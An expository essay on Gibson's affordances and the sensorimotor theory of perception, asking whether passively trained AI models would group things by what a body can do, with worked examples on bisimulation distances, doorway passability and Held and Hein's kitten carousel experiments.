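# Affordances, sensorimotor theories of perception and the categories of passively trained AI models

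## Two theories that tie perception to action, and what passive training means

An affordance is a possibility for action that the surroundings offer to a creature or machine with a given body. The surface of a pond affords support to a water bug, but a cow would sink. The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun and used a similar contrast between water bugs and heavy land animals as one of his first examples in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*.

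If we group places by whether they can support an animal's weight, the pond belongs with floors and pavements for the bug, and with the open air beyond a cliff edge for the cow. An artificial intelligence (AI) model trained only on photographs has no weight or legs. It might group the pond as the bug would, as the cow would, or by something that matters to neither, such as colour or the reeds along the bank.

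Gibson's theory of perception and the sensorimotor contingency theory both bear on which of these to expect. The psychologist O'Regan and the philosopher Noë proposed the second in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001). It holds that seeing is a way of exploring the world, guided by a practical grasp of how sensory input changes as one moves. Both theories are mainly about animals and people. Many AI models learn by passive training, which neither theory was developed to explain. A passively trained model learns from recorded data without choosing any of the actions that produced it.

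### Gibson: information in the light

Surfaces reflect light in all directions, so light reaches any point where an eye might be from every side, and it varies by direction depending on what lies there. Gibson called this pattern the ambient optic array. It changes in lawful ways when the observer moves. As someone walks towards a wall, its visible texture expands, and it does so very rapidly just before contact. Gibson took this rapid expansion to be the information for an imminent collision.

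Other features of the array, called invariants, stay constant while everything around them changes. Mossio and Taraborelli (2008), in *Action-Dependent Perceptual Invariants*, give the cross ratio as a classical case. For four points A, B, C and D in order along a straight line, the cross ratio is (AD × BC) / (AC × BD). Four fence posts a metre apart give (3 × 1) / (2 × 2) = 0.75. Seen at a slant, the posts appear closer together towards the far end, at image positions such as 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5, but the ratio is still 0.75. It stays the same from any viewpoint off the line as long as the posts don't move relative to each other, so a constant ratio carries the information that the row is rigid.

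For Gibson, affordances are a more complicated case of the same thing. A surface supports an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough, and all four properties must be measured relative to the animal, as a seat is measured against the sitter's knees. Gibson argued that if light specifies each property, it also specifies their combination, and that there is no reason a visual system that picks up simple invariants could not also pick up compound ones. On this view, the observer perceives directly that the ground will hold, without first perceiving its tilt and texture and inferring the rest. Chemero (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *Affordances*, illustrates this with an ant at a glob of honey. An ant that perceives that the glob is edible need not identify it as honey, remember that honey contains sugar and that it can eat sugars, and then infer that it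 can eat the honey.

The argument is weakest for compound invariants. The invariant for a row of posts is easy to write down, but Gibson's chapter has no formula for "this will hold my weight". He asked experimenters to find an exact mathematical description. Later experiments have filled part of the gap, beginning with work showing that people judge whether they can climb stairs by the height of the steps relative to their legs.

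Gibson also held that affordances don't depend on what anyone wants. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had argued that a postbox invites people to use it only when they have a letter to post. Gibson replied that the box always affords mailing letters to people who write them in a community with a postal system, whether or not they feel drawn to it. He added that perceiving an affordance is not the same as classifying an object. A person can perceive that a stone could serve as a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or a pendulum bob without classifying or naming it.

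That denial matters for AI because researchers usually ask how a model groups its inputs. An action-relative category groups things by what a particular agent can do with them, so its boundary changes when the agent's body or available actions change. The idea draws on Gibson's work but adds sorting into categories, which he did not require. A single stone belongs to many such categories at once.

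Light can also mislead. Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk laid a sturdy sheet of glass over a drop, and many crawling infants patted the glass but would not crawl onto it. The glass would have held them, but the light specified a drop. The infants could at least check what they saw by touch, which a model trained only on pictures cannot do.

Gibson's writing left it unclear whether an affordance belongs to the object alone or to the object and the animal together. Chemero recounts that in 1981 Michael Turvey and colleagues defined affordances as dispositions of objects. Fragility is one such disposition, since an intact pane of glass is fragile before anyone strikes it. A staircase is likewise climbable, and climbing happens when an animal with the matching ability, which Turvey and colleagues named an effectivity, encounters it. Thomas Stoffregen and Chemero himself proposed in 2003 that affordances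 are relations between animals and features of the environment. Chemero, who is therefore a party to the dispute, grants that most experimental work rests on the dispositional view. He thinks the choice depends mainly on whether one cares more about a rigorous scientific setting or about Gibson's intentions.

Whether affordances are dispositions or relations matters for a model without a body. If support for water bugs is a disposition of the pond, it is there for any system to register, even when no bug is present. If it is a relation between the pond and the bug, the model is not part of it and can at most register how the pond relates to another body. Gibson's theory allows for this. He thought a child begins with what things afford her own body and must then learn what they afford other people. A model without a body would have to begin with what things afford other people.

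### O'Regan and Noë: mastery of how input changes

O'Regan and Noë began by asking why signals from the eye yield sights and signals from the ear yield sounds, when both are the same sort of nervous event. The traditional answer, which goes back to the physiologist Johannes Müller, is that each nerve pathway has its own quality. O'Regan and Noë object that the location of a group of neurons doesn't explain why its activity should be visual. They compare the brain to engineers who must work out the scrambled controls of a submarine. In their view, sensorimotor contingencies distinguish the senses. These are the lawful ways in which sensory input changes when the perceiver moves.

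When the eye turns, the image shifts across the retina and its lines bend. The image expands when the body moves forward and goes blank when the eyelids close. Blinking doesn't affect a sound, but turning the head changes the delay between its reaching one ear and the other, and moving towards the source changes mainly its loudness and hardly its frequency. Seeing and hearing therefore differ in how movement changes what is sensed, much as riding a horse differs from riding a motorcycle, and neither needs an inner essence to make it seeing or hearing.

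Those laws come from the sense organ, while others come from the objects. A coin looks elliptical when tilted, and walking round a jug brings its handle in and out of view. O'Regan and Noë also give the example of a long straight line. If the eye moves along it, the line keeps stimulating the same receptors, so the input does not change. This would be true even if the retina were corrugated or the optic nerve fibres were shuffled at random, so the law picks out straightness whatever code the nervous system uses.

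This independence from the code makes the theory interesting for sensors that no human has. A machine that could slide a radar antenna along a wall might find the wall's straightness in the same way, however strange its readings looked to a person. But a law of this kind relates movement to changes in input, and a system that cannot move its sensor and has no record of how the sensor moved receives only the changes in input.

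On this theory, knowing the laws is a skill, and the perceiver need not be able to state them. O'Regan and Noë illustrate this with a missile that homes in on an aircraft. When the missile turns left, the target shifts right in its sights, and the guidance system has mastery of such changes if it adjusts to them and stays on course. If the system is out of order, the camera still takes in information about the scene, but the missile does not use it properly.

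A passively trained model looks much like the broken missile. But O'Regan and Noë allow that even the broken system has "a kind of ineffectual mastery", and add that mastery makes sense only relative to a system's purpose and usual setting. They also describe their proposal as a general framework that no experiment can verify directly, so anyone who wants predictions about AI models has to derive them from it.

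### Where the theories part, and what happens to the inner picture

O'Regan and Noë consider Gibson's affordances strongly related to their own approach, and other writers have treated the two theories as variations on one. Mossio and Taraborelli found a difference between them that becomes important when the learner cannot move. They take over a formal statement of the sensorimotor law, which in slightly simplified notation runs as follows. Let M be the motor command, P the configuration of the body, E the surroundings and S the sensory input. The command sets the configuration, P = f(M). Configuration and surroundings together set the input, S = g(P, E). Hence

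S = g(f(M), E).

A sensorimotor invariant is a regularity in how M and S vary together, so it can't be stated without mentioning M. An ecological invariant, in Gibson's sense, is a regularity in S under some transformation, whatever its cause. The fence posts keep their ratio of 0.75 whether the observer walks past the fence or a lorry carries the fence past the observer. Consistent with this, experiments since the 1950s have found that people sitting still can see an object's depth from how its parts move relative to one another.

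An ordinary video contains a sequence of S without M. On Gibson's account, the video may already contain the invariants that matter, and a model trained only on video might pick them up. On the sensorimotor account, the video lacks half of what makes up perception, unless the model can reconstruct a substitute for M from the changes between frames.

This gives passive learning only qualified support from Gibson. His followers hold that patterns of light count as information only for an animal with something to do. Mossio and Taraborelli reconcile the two positions by distinguishing goal-directed action from the particular movement involved. Ecological psychologists consider the action essential but the movement interchangeable. They could grant that a model extracts the invariants for support and still deny that it perceives an affordance, because nothing is at stake for the model.

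Both theories also reject a view assumed in most AI research, that perceiving means building an inner picture of the world. For Gibson, the information is in the light and the animal picks it up. For O'Regan and Noë, the outside world serves as its own memory, which the eyes can consult at will. In their view, the impression of seeing a whole scene in detail resembles the impression that the refrigerator light is always on, because it is on whenever one checks. Applying either theory to what goes on inside a model therefore means reinterpreting the theory, and that reinterpretation needs a defence.

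The word "representation" is defensible here because it means only the pattern of internal activity with which a model responds to an input, in practice a long list of numbers. The pattern need not resemble anything, and nobody inside the model need look at it. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, firmly rejects the inner picture but still thinks it very likely that the brain contains internal representations, in the sense of states that bear content. If an animal steps on to the floor but stops at the pond, something in the animal must differ between the two occasions. Similarly, one can ask which differences in a model's input change its activity and which do not. Gibson's theory and the sensorimotor theory both have implications for that question. Translating the theories into claims about a model's activity cannot capture the experience of seeing, which O'Regan and Noë set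 out to explain, and a list of numbers does not settle whether a model has that experience.

### Three claims about perception and action

The claim that perception depends on action can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The *capacity claim* is that perceiving requires the capacity to act. Noë defends its strongest form, that only a creature with certain bodily skills, such as familiarity with how eye or hand movements change sensation, could be a perceiver. The opposing view, which the philosopher Susan Hurley named the input-output picture, treats movement as a way to get new input, much as moving a camera lets it take new photographs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015), everyone agrees that action is a means to perception, but they disagree about whether it is also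 part of what perception is.

Noë draws support from experiments with spectacles that distort the scene. A wearer in Ivo Kohler's experiments reported that walls suddenly slanted, a truck began to bend and houses seemed to topple as he moved his head. The light reaching his eyes was sharply focused and full of information, but the spectacles had disrupted the relation between his movements and his sensations. Noë concludes that the man had partly ceased to see. This inference is open to question, since the man still recognised the truck and the houses, and people who see while paralysed are a harder problem for Noë's view. For an AI model, the capacity claim determines whether the word "perceive" applies, but it does not predict what measurements of the model's internal activity will show.

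The *learning claim* is that learning to perceive requires acting. The psychologist Richard Held tested a version of it with prisms that shifted the visible scene to one side. Some participants moved a visible hand back and forth in time with a metronome. For others, an experimenter moved the hand at the same rate, so the overall pattern of visual stimulation was identical. Held reported that only those who moved their own hand adapted to the prisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later experimenters found that people also adapted when someone else moved their limbs, and even when they kept still, if the conflict between where the hand looked and felt to be was conspicuous enough. One explanation of Held's result is that people locate a limb by feel more accurately when they move it themselves, which makes the conflict easier to notice.

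If that is right, acting is an unusually good source of information, but a learner can sometimes get the same information elsewhere, and a recording might be enough. However, the prism studies tested adults who could already see and had one discrepancy to correct, so they provide little evidence about a learner that starts from nothing.

According to the *selection claim*, the actions available to a creature determine which distinctions are worth keeping. Gibson thought perception was economical in this sense: people can discriminate a thing's colour, texture and composition if an experimenter asks them to, but they normally attend to what it affords them. Bisimulation, a related formal idea in AI research, treats two situations as the same when every available action has the same rewards and consequences in both. The selection claim is the one that yields predictions about how creatures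 group things. For example, if the cow had the bug's weight and feet, the pond should move from one of the cow's categories to another.

A person can accept the selection claim and reject the other two. They could consistently hold that a motionless observer who learned everything from film perceives perfectly well, and that creatures that act will still come to sort the world by their actions. The selection claim is awkward to apply to a passively trained model, because the model could not act during training and something else must have determined which distinctions it kept.

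### What a passively trained model learns from

Passive training data may or may not contain agents' actions, and these two kinds of data give very different grounds for expecting action-relative categories. Recordings from a fixed weather radar sweeping an empty sea, or from a seismometer in a quiet region, come close to containing no actions. Recordings completely free of actions are rarer than they seem, because even a satellite on a fixed orbit photographs roads and ploughed fields, which are traces of what people do with their bodies.

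Other recordings contain the actions of other agents. These include films of people cooking, and also ordinary photographs, since somebody chose where to stand and point the camera. Nearly all text belongs here too, because what people write about a pond, for example, reflects the fact that they get wet in it. A model that learns from such data and ends up grouping things by what a human can do may have copied the grouping from the people who made the recordings. These recordings also differ in whether they include the commands, as a log from a remotely driven robot does, or only the visible results. If the commands are included, the data contain both M and S, even though the learner chose neither. The learner still sees only what others chose to try, which rarely includes walking across a pond.

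Training stops being passive when the data include the learner's own actions. A robot produces such data when it practises grasping, and so does a language model when a later stage of training rewards or penalises its own answers. Many current systems are trained passively first and then on their own actions, so a finding about a finished system may not apply to passive learning.

Most passive training works by prediction. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. The training program hides part of a recording, such as the next word of a text, a patch of a photograph or the next frame of a film, and the network computes a guess from the rest, which the program scores. For text, the usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if p was one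 half and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats the process with other fragments many millions of times.

Nothing in this procedure refers to a body. Training keeps a distinction if it helps to lower the penalty, and this criterion replaces available actions in the selection claim. In practice, the two criteria can favor the same distinctions. A network that has to predict how a story continues after a man steps off the jetty will do better if its activity separates water from planks, and so separates what holds a man from what does not. A network that predicts hidden patches of photographs will also separate water from planks, but quite possibly by ripples and wood grain alone, so it might group a pond with a sheet of rippled glass.

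Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, to test whether some information can be read from that activity. For example, a researcher can show a trained network pictures of surfaces that people have labelled as able or unable to hold an adult, and record the activity each picture produces, without changing the network's weights. The probe, often just a weighted sum with a cut-off, is trained to predict the label from the activity and then tested on new pictures. Success counts for more when the same probe does badly on the raw pixels or on a network with random weights, since otherwise the labels may have been easy to predict before the network was trained.

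A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it or groups things by it. Probes on a single network might detect that a person would sink at a given spot, that a water bug would stand there, and that the photograph was taken in autumn. To learn whether the model groups surfaces by what they support, one has to compare its patterns of activity and see whether the patterns for two surfaces that support the same body are more similar than those for two that merely look alike. Probes are also poorly suited to showing whether such a grouping is foreign to human bodies, because a probe can only detect a distinction that somebody has already thought to label.

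## One room and three bodies: a worked example

### Steps and gaps measured against the body

The boundary of an action-relative category depends on the body, and psychologists have measured where people place it for two everyday actions. In 1984 William Warren showed short and tall participants steps of different heights and asked which ones they could climb. He defined the critical height as the one people called climbable half the time. According to *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, tall participants had a higher critical height than short ones, but in both groups it was about 0.88 times leg length.

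Warren also modeled the limit biomechanically, with the critical height equal to the length of the whole leg plus the upper leg minus the lower leg. The standing leg holds the hip one leg length above the floor, the raised thigh lifts the knee above the hip, and the shin hangs down from the knee. For an 80 cm leg, with 35 cm above the knee and 45 cm below it, the limit is 80 + 35 − 45 = 70 cm, or about 0.88 of the leg's length.

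In *Information Is Where You Find It*, Warren (2021) describes a similar study of gaps that he and Suzanne Whang published in 1987. Large and small adults walked through openings of various widths. Both groups began to turn their shoulders when the opening was narrower than about 1.3 times their shoulder width, which left a margin for the body's sway. *Visual self-motion information contributes to passable width perception* adds that the ratio rose with walking speed, so the boundary depends on how people move as well as on their size. When people only judged whether they could walk straight through, they put the limit at 1.16 shoulder widths, whether they looked with one eye from a fixed spot 5 m away or with both eyes while walking closer.

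The judgements need a source of scale, because a narrow gap nearby can fill the same visual angle as a wide one further off. Warren and Whang proposed that the observer's own eye height supplies it. Let G be the width of the gap, E the eye height, β half the visual angle that the gap fills, and α the angle from the horizon down to the foot of the gap. Then

G / E = 2 tan β / tan α.

For a gap 0.6 m wide and 5 m away, seen from an eye height of 1.6 m, tan β is 0.06 and tan α is 0.32, so the ratio of gap width to eye height, 2 tan β / tan α, is 0.375. At 3 m both tangents are larger, but the ratio is the same. Shoulder width is about a quarter of eye height, so a limit of 1.16 shoulder widths is 0.29 eye heights. Warren and Whang tested this by secretly raising the floor on the far side of a viewing screen, which brought the foot of the gap closer to the horizon and increased the ratio. Participants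 accepted narrower gaps, and their limit was again 0.29 of the eye height implied by the false floor.

This is close to the exact description Gibson wanted, at least for one affordance. It also matters for passive training, because both angles can be measured in a single photograph if the floor and the horizon can be located. A network trained on photographs could in principle measure every gap in units of camera height. To convert camera heights into shoulder widths, it would need information about shoulder width, which people can learn by walking through doors.

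A flying animal has a harder problem, since its height above the ground varies and so gives it no fixed scale. Warren reports that bumblebees, large or small, begin to turn sideways when a gap is narrower than about two wingspans. Before a narrow gap they hover and swing from side to side, up to ten times. Warren suggests that a bee gets the scale from the roll of its body, which determines how fast it accelerates sideways. The behaviour fits this suggestion but does not prove it. If it is right, a film from a camera on the bee's head would lack the scale, because the bee keeps its head level while its body rolls, and the recording would also have to include the roll.

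### Four openings

This example is invented. A room has four openings in its walls, all tall enough for anything in the room. Opening A is 0.6 m wide and starts at floor level. B is equally wide but has a sill 0.5 m high. C starts at floor level and is only 0.35 m wide. D is 0.8 m wide, with a sill 1.5 m high.

A person, a wheeled robot and a drone each try to leave the room. The person has shoulders 0.45 m across and legs 0.8 m long, and walks straight ahead. By the human ratios, this person needs an opening about 0.59 m wide and can climb a step about 0.7 m high. The robot is 0.3 m wide and cannot cross a sill. The drone is 0.5 m wide and can fly at any height, but cannot tilt to fit through a narrower gap. We assume that each machine can fit through any opening wider than its body.

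| Opening | Width | Sill | Person | Robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 m | none | passes | passes | passes |
| B | 0.6 m | 0.5 m | passes | blocked | passes |
| C | 0.35 m | none | blocked | passes | blocked |
| D | 0.8 m | 1.5 m | blocked | blocked | passes |

The person groups A with B, and C with D. The robot groups A with C, and B with D. The drone groups A, B and D together and leaves C on its own. No two openings are in the same group for all three bodies. The robot and the drone both group B with D, the robot because both sills stop it and the drone because neither does.

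Changing the available actions can have the same effect as changing the body. If the person may turn sideways and has a chest less than 0.35 m deep, they can also pass through C.

### A distance with the actions inside it

Bisimulation makes this kind of grouping exact. It applies to a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent making choices, which lists the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) defines two states as bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. The definition refers to itself, but a program can compute the groups by starting with all the states in one group and repeatedly splitting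 any group whose states differ in these rewards or probabilities.

Exact equality is a severe standard. If a draught stops the drone at B once in a hundred attempts, B is no longer bisimilar to A. Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance, which is zero only for bisimilar states:

d(s, s′) = max over all actions a of [ c₁ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + c₂ K(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ].

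Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next states. K, the Kantorovich distance, is the least work needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other, as if they were piles of earth and moving a unit of earth between two states took work equal to the distance d between them. The constants c₁ and c₂ set how much present rewards count relative to later consequences. Ferns and colleagues suggest 1 − γ and γ, where γ is a number below 1 that measures how much the agent values the future, and *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) still uses these as the standard weights.

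To calculate the distance between A and C for the person, let γ = 0.9 and suppose the only action is to go straight ahead, with a reward of 1 for every step that ends on the far side of the wall. Going ahead earns 1 at A and 0 at C, so the reward term is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. For the other term, going ahead from A takes the person to the far side, while going ahead from C leaves them at C, so K is the distance between the far side and C, which we can call x. The person stays put in both of these places, earning 1 per step on the far side and 0 at C, so x = 0.1 + 0.9x, which gives x = 1. The distance between A and C is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, the largest possible.

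Both terms are zero for A and B. C and D earn nothing and leave the person in place, so their distance y satisfies y = 0.9y and is also zero. A computer would reach these values by setting all distances to zero and applying the formula repeatedly. The distance between A and C would be 0.1 after the first round, 0.19 after the second and 0.271 after the third, and would come within 0.01 of its final value after 44 rounds.

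When the robot replaces the person, the room and the formula stay the same but the outcomes of going ahead change, so the distance between A and C falls to 0 and the distance between A and B rises to 1. For the drone in the draught, the distance between A and B is about 0.001, which describes them more sensibly than the label "different" would.

The distance is a maximum over the agent's own actions, so we have to list those actions before we can compute it. Suppose the person can now also go through sideways. The distance between C and D rises from 0 to 1, because the new action succeeds at C and fails at D. A and C remain at distance 1, since walking straight ahead still works at A but not at C. Bisimulation now gives three groups, although in ordinary speech A, B and C are all passable, because it separates openings that need different movements even when the person can get through both.

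The same formula can be extended to compare states across bodies, such as C for the person and B for the robot, provided that both bodies share one set of actions. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extend the distance to states in two different decision processes and prove that it keeps the main properties of a distance. If "go ahead" counts as the same action for both bodies, the person at C and the robot at B are at distance zero, since neither gets anywhere. The formula doesn't determine whether a drone's climb corresponds to a person's step, so somebody has to decide that beforehand. For effectors very unlike human limbs, most of the difficulty may lie in that decision.

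Bisimulation also depends on rewards, which Gibson's affordances do not. A robot rewarded for finding red door frames would have to distinguish openings by colour. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) defines affordances in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, without referring to reward. In this definition, an *intent* is the result that an action is supposed to have, expressed as probabilities of next states. An action satisfies its intent in a given state if the total variation distance between the actual and intended probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences, is no more than a chosen tolerance ε. An affordance is a set of pairs, each made up of a state and an action that satisfies its intent there.

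If the intent is to end up on the far side, the person's affordance contains "go ahead at A" and "go ahead at B". At the draughty B, the drone misses its intent by 0.01, so its affordance contains "go ahead at B" if ε is at least 0.01. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine, which affords making coffee even to an agent that is about to go to bed and would be worse off for drinking it. This agrees with Gibson's answer about the postbox. However, somebody must specify the intents in advance, which Khetarpal and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

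Experiments by Khetarpal and colleagues suggest why an agent might come to sort its world in this way. In one, a simulated agent moved around a square box divided by a wall. A small network learned from random moves which actions would succeed where, and a second network learned to predict the results of only the moves that the first classed as likely to succeed. The researchers then tested a leftward move longer than any in training. All five networks trained in this way made reasonable predictions, compared with only one of five trained on every move. When the long move pointed into the wall, the networks trained on every move predicted that the agent would pass through it, while the network that identified successful moves ruled it out. In a separate grid world, an agent with little data planned best when it considered an intermediate number of actions, and with more data it did better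 to consider more. These worlds are very small, but the results show that an agent can benefit from ignoring actions it cannot perform, especially when it has little experience.

A learned affordance can be wrong. *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (Liao and Holz, 2025) distinguishes the actions that are physically feasible for someone from those the person infers to be feasible. Khetarpal and colleagues define affordances in terms of feasible actions, but their trained network infers which actions are feasible. Training the network required records of which action the agent took each time.

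### What a predictor keeps

A network could instead learn from photographs of doorways, with no record of anyone's actions. The doorways are all equally wide, but their lighting and sill height vary independently. Lighting contributes a variance of 9 to the pixels, and sill height contributes a variance of 1. The network must compress each photograph into one number, a weighted sum of lighting and sill height, and then reconstruct the photograph from that number with as little squared error as possible.

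If the network records only the lighting, its average penalty is 1, which is the variance of the sill height. If it records only the sill height, the penalty is 9. A weighted sum of the two can't do better than lighting alone, because it can account for at most 9 of the total variance of 10. Training therefore pushes the network to record the lighting and discard the sill height.

Keeping the lighting instead of the sill height is the wrong choice for the wheeled robot. If half the doorways have sills and the robot receives only the network's number, it can only guess which ones it can enter. A network trained to predict whether the robot gets through would keep the sill height and discard the lighting. The passive network was trained to reconstruct photographs, and keeping the lighting is right for that task because lighting changes more pixels than the sill does.

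Real networks have room for far more than one number. With room for two, the passive network keeps both quantities and the penalty falls to zero. A probe that checks whether the second number exceeds a cut-off will then identify every doorway that the robot can enter. But the network may still not group doorways by whether the robot can enter them. For example, three photographs might have lighting and sill heights of (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 2) in the units above. The robot can enter the first two doorways but not the third. Yet the first is 6 units from the second and only 2 from the third, so a researcher who compared the patterns of activity would find the first doorway grouped with the blocked one, which has the same lighting.

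The result depends partly on how the researcher measures similarity. If the researcher first rescales both numbers to have equal variance, the two distances become equal, and stretching the sill axis further would sort the doorways into the robot's groups. To support a claim about how a model groups things, the researcher therefore has to choose the measure before looking for the grouping. Otherwise, the researcher could make almost any information that a probe can find look like a category.

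The definition of an action-relative category provides a further test. The cut-off on sill height is near zero for the robot and about 0.7 m for the person, and the drone doesn't need one. If the network grouped doorways by what some body could do, changing that body and retraining should move the boundary. In this example no body entered the training, so there is nothing to change, and the two numbers would be the same whichever of the three bodies was waiting outside.

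Photographs can carry information about passability if they contain traces of people. Suppose the building's owners hang lamps only above openings that people use. Lighting now indicates which openings a person can pass, and the network with one number keeps that information without any pressure to sort by passability. Films of people using the doorways can have a stronger effect, because the sill, like the water beside the jetty, helps to predict what happens next. If forgetting the sill now adds 10 to the penalty, for a total of 11, the network will do better to forget the lighting, which adds only 9. It would then keep a distinction that matters for human legs. Similarly, *Body size as a metric for the affordable world* found a boundary near human body size in people's judgements of objects, and language models show a modest version of it. This distinction would not serve the robot well,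 because it needs to know that the step at B, which is easy for a person, is a barrier.

### Agents that can reach many goals

So far, acting has been a reason to discard information. A robot whose only goal is to leave the room can ignore the lighting. But acting can also require an agent to keep information. In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent able to reach a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its world. The model consists of the probabilities P(s, a) that also appear in the bisimulation distance.

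The theorem makes strong assumptions. The world has a finite number of states, its rules do not change, and the agent observes its state completely. Every state can be reached from every other. The agent must also handle goals made up of many steps in sequence, and its chance of success on each goal must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a drone gets through a windy opening in 70% of attempts, but a researcher doesn't know this figure. The researcher offers it a choice between two goals for its next ten attempts: to get through at most k times, or to get through more than k times. The two goals begin with different actions, so the researcher can tell from the drone's first move which it has chosen. A competent drone picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. With k = 6, it has a 65% chance of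 getting through more than six times and should choose that goal. With k = 7, the chance of more than seven successes is only 38%, so it should switch. The researcher can infer from the switch that the success rate is near 7 in 10. The estimate is finer with longer sequences of attempts and more accurate with a more reliable agent. Richens and colleagues also showed that the argument fails for agents that pursue only immediate, one-step goals, since such an agent can succeed without a model of this kind.

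This limits the selection claim. If lighting is part of the state and one of the goals is to reach the far side while it is dark, the agent must be able to predict the lighting too. An agent with one goal may merge states whose differences don't affect that goal, but each additional goal can force it to separate some of them. A very general agent might therefore be closer to the predictor that kept both numbers than to the robot that tracked only sills. The theorem shows that a researcher can recover the probabilities from the agent's behaviour, but not how the agent's internal activity is arranged, so it doesn't settle how the agent would group states. It also doesn't apply to a passively trained model that makes no choices.

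Even the general agent's model depends on its body, because P(s, a) covers only the actions that the agent has. At B and at D, the wheeled robot's model predicts that driving ahead will leave it where it is. The robot may have to tell the two places apart to reach a goal such as "wait at B", but whether the sill is 0.5 m or 1.5 m high makes no difference to the result of any of its actions. If an engineer then fits a platform that lifts the robot by a metre, it can get through B but still not D, and the old model has no prediction for the new action at either place.

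## Kittens carried by other kittens, and people who cannot act

The robot with the new lifting platform sees as well as before but has no experience of lifting. In 1963 Richard Held, whose prism experiments tested the learning claim in adults, and his colleague Alan Hein reported on kittens in a similar position with respect to walking. Their paper, *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*, became the standard evidence that an animal must act to learn to perceive.

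### The carousel

The apparatus was a small roundabout inside a drum with striped walls. A kitten in a harness was attached to one end of a bar that turned on a central post. This kitten could walk round the post in either direction and turn left or right. A second kitten rode in a gondola at the other end. A mechanical linkage passed the walking kitten's movements on to the gondola, so when the walker turned left, the rider did too. Because the walls looked much the same from either end, the two kittens saw nearly the same sequence of images. The rider could move its legs, but this didn't affect where it went.

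Held and Hein used ten pairs of kittens. Eight pairs lived in darkness until they were 8 to 12 weeks old, when the active kitten was strong enough to pull the load. They then spent three hours a day in the carousel and the rest of the time in the dark with their mothers and litter-mates. From the age of two weeks, the other two pairs spent three hours a day in a lit room, in holders that stopped them from walking. They entered the carousel at ten weeks.

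To test paw placement, an experimenter held a kitten by the body and lowered it towards the edge of a table. A kitten that can guide its legs by sight stretches out its forepaws before it touches the table. The experimenters also moved an object quickly towards each kitten's face to see if it blinked. For another test, they used the visual cliff, the glass-covered drop that Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk used with infants. The kitten stood on a bridge between a shallow side and a deep side and could step down onto either.

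In the eight pairs raised in the dark, the active kittens began to stretch out their paws after an average of about 30 hours in the carousel. Their passive partners did not, despite spending the same amount of time there. Every active kitten stepped down on the shallow side of the cliff in all 12 trials, while the passive kittens chose each side about equally often. Only the active kittens blinked at the approaching object. The two remaining pairs showed the same difference even after about six weeks in the carousel.

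The passive kittens were not blind. Their pupils contracted in bright light, their eyes followed moving objects, and they placed their paws normally once a surface touched them. Held and Hein then let the passive kittens from the eight pairs run about in a lit room. After 48 hours, these kittens stretched out their paws and avoided the deep side.

### What the passive kittens lacked

The passive kittens may have been unable to see how deep the drop was, or they may have seen it but been unable to use what they saw to guide their legs. Or they may have paid too little attention to the stripes going by to learn much from them.

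The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks the passive kittens probably saw normally. In *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception* (2006), he points out that after their release they walked about and responded to objects, though clumsily. He argues that the active and passive kittens may have had the same visual experiences, but that only the active ones knew what those experiences meant for their bodies. The tests cannot rule this out, because each required a movement. The missing blink fits his view least well, since blinking doesn't require practice at walking, but a kitten may still have to learn to blink at approaching objects. Testing whether the kittens looked longer when an object's distance changed would have come closer to measuring depth perception alone.

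In 1970 Hein, Held and E. C. Gower made the comparison within individual kittens. They covered one of a kitten's eyes while it walked and the other while the apparatus carried it. When the kitten later used the eye that had been open during walking, it stretched out its legs towards an approaching surface and avoided the deep side of the cliff. With the other eye it failed both tests. Weak legs or a general fear of moving cannot explain this, because the kitten used the same legs with either eye. It lacked either depth perception through the eye that had been open while it was carried or a connection between that eye and its legs. Inattention could also explain the result, since the kitten may have watched less closely while being carried.

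Guiding the body by sight also turned out to involve several separate skills. Hein and Held found in 1967 that kittens raised without seeing their own forelegs stretched them towards a surface but could not aim them. The same kittens could guide their walking by sight.

Richard Walk and two colleagues later tested the role of attention in *Attention and the Depth Perception of Kittens* (1988). Some of their kittens could not walk around but watched toy cars racing on a track. Others rode in a go-cart that moved when they lifted their heads and closed a small switch. Both groups later distinguished the deep side from the shallow one, but kittens that had spent a similar time in the light with less to hold their attention did not. Walk and his colleagues concluded that the passengers in the original carousel had probably failed because they paid too little attention.

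This is good evidence that a kitten can learn about depth without walking through the scene, but weaker evidence that it can learn without moving at all. The kittens watching the cars moved their heads freely and often, and each head movement makes near objects shift in view more than distant ones. Walk's group considered these movements unimportant, but the experiment could not separate their effect from that of attention, since a kitten turns its head to follow things that interest it.

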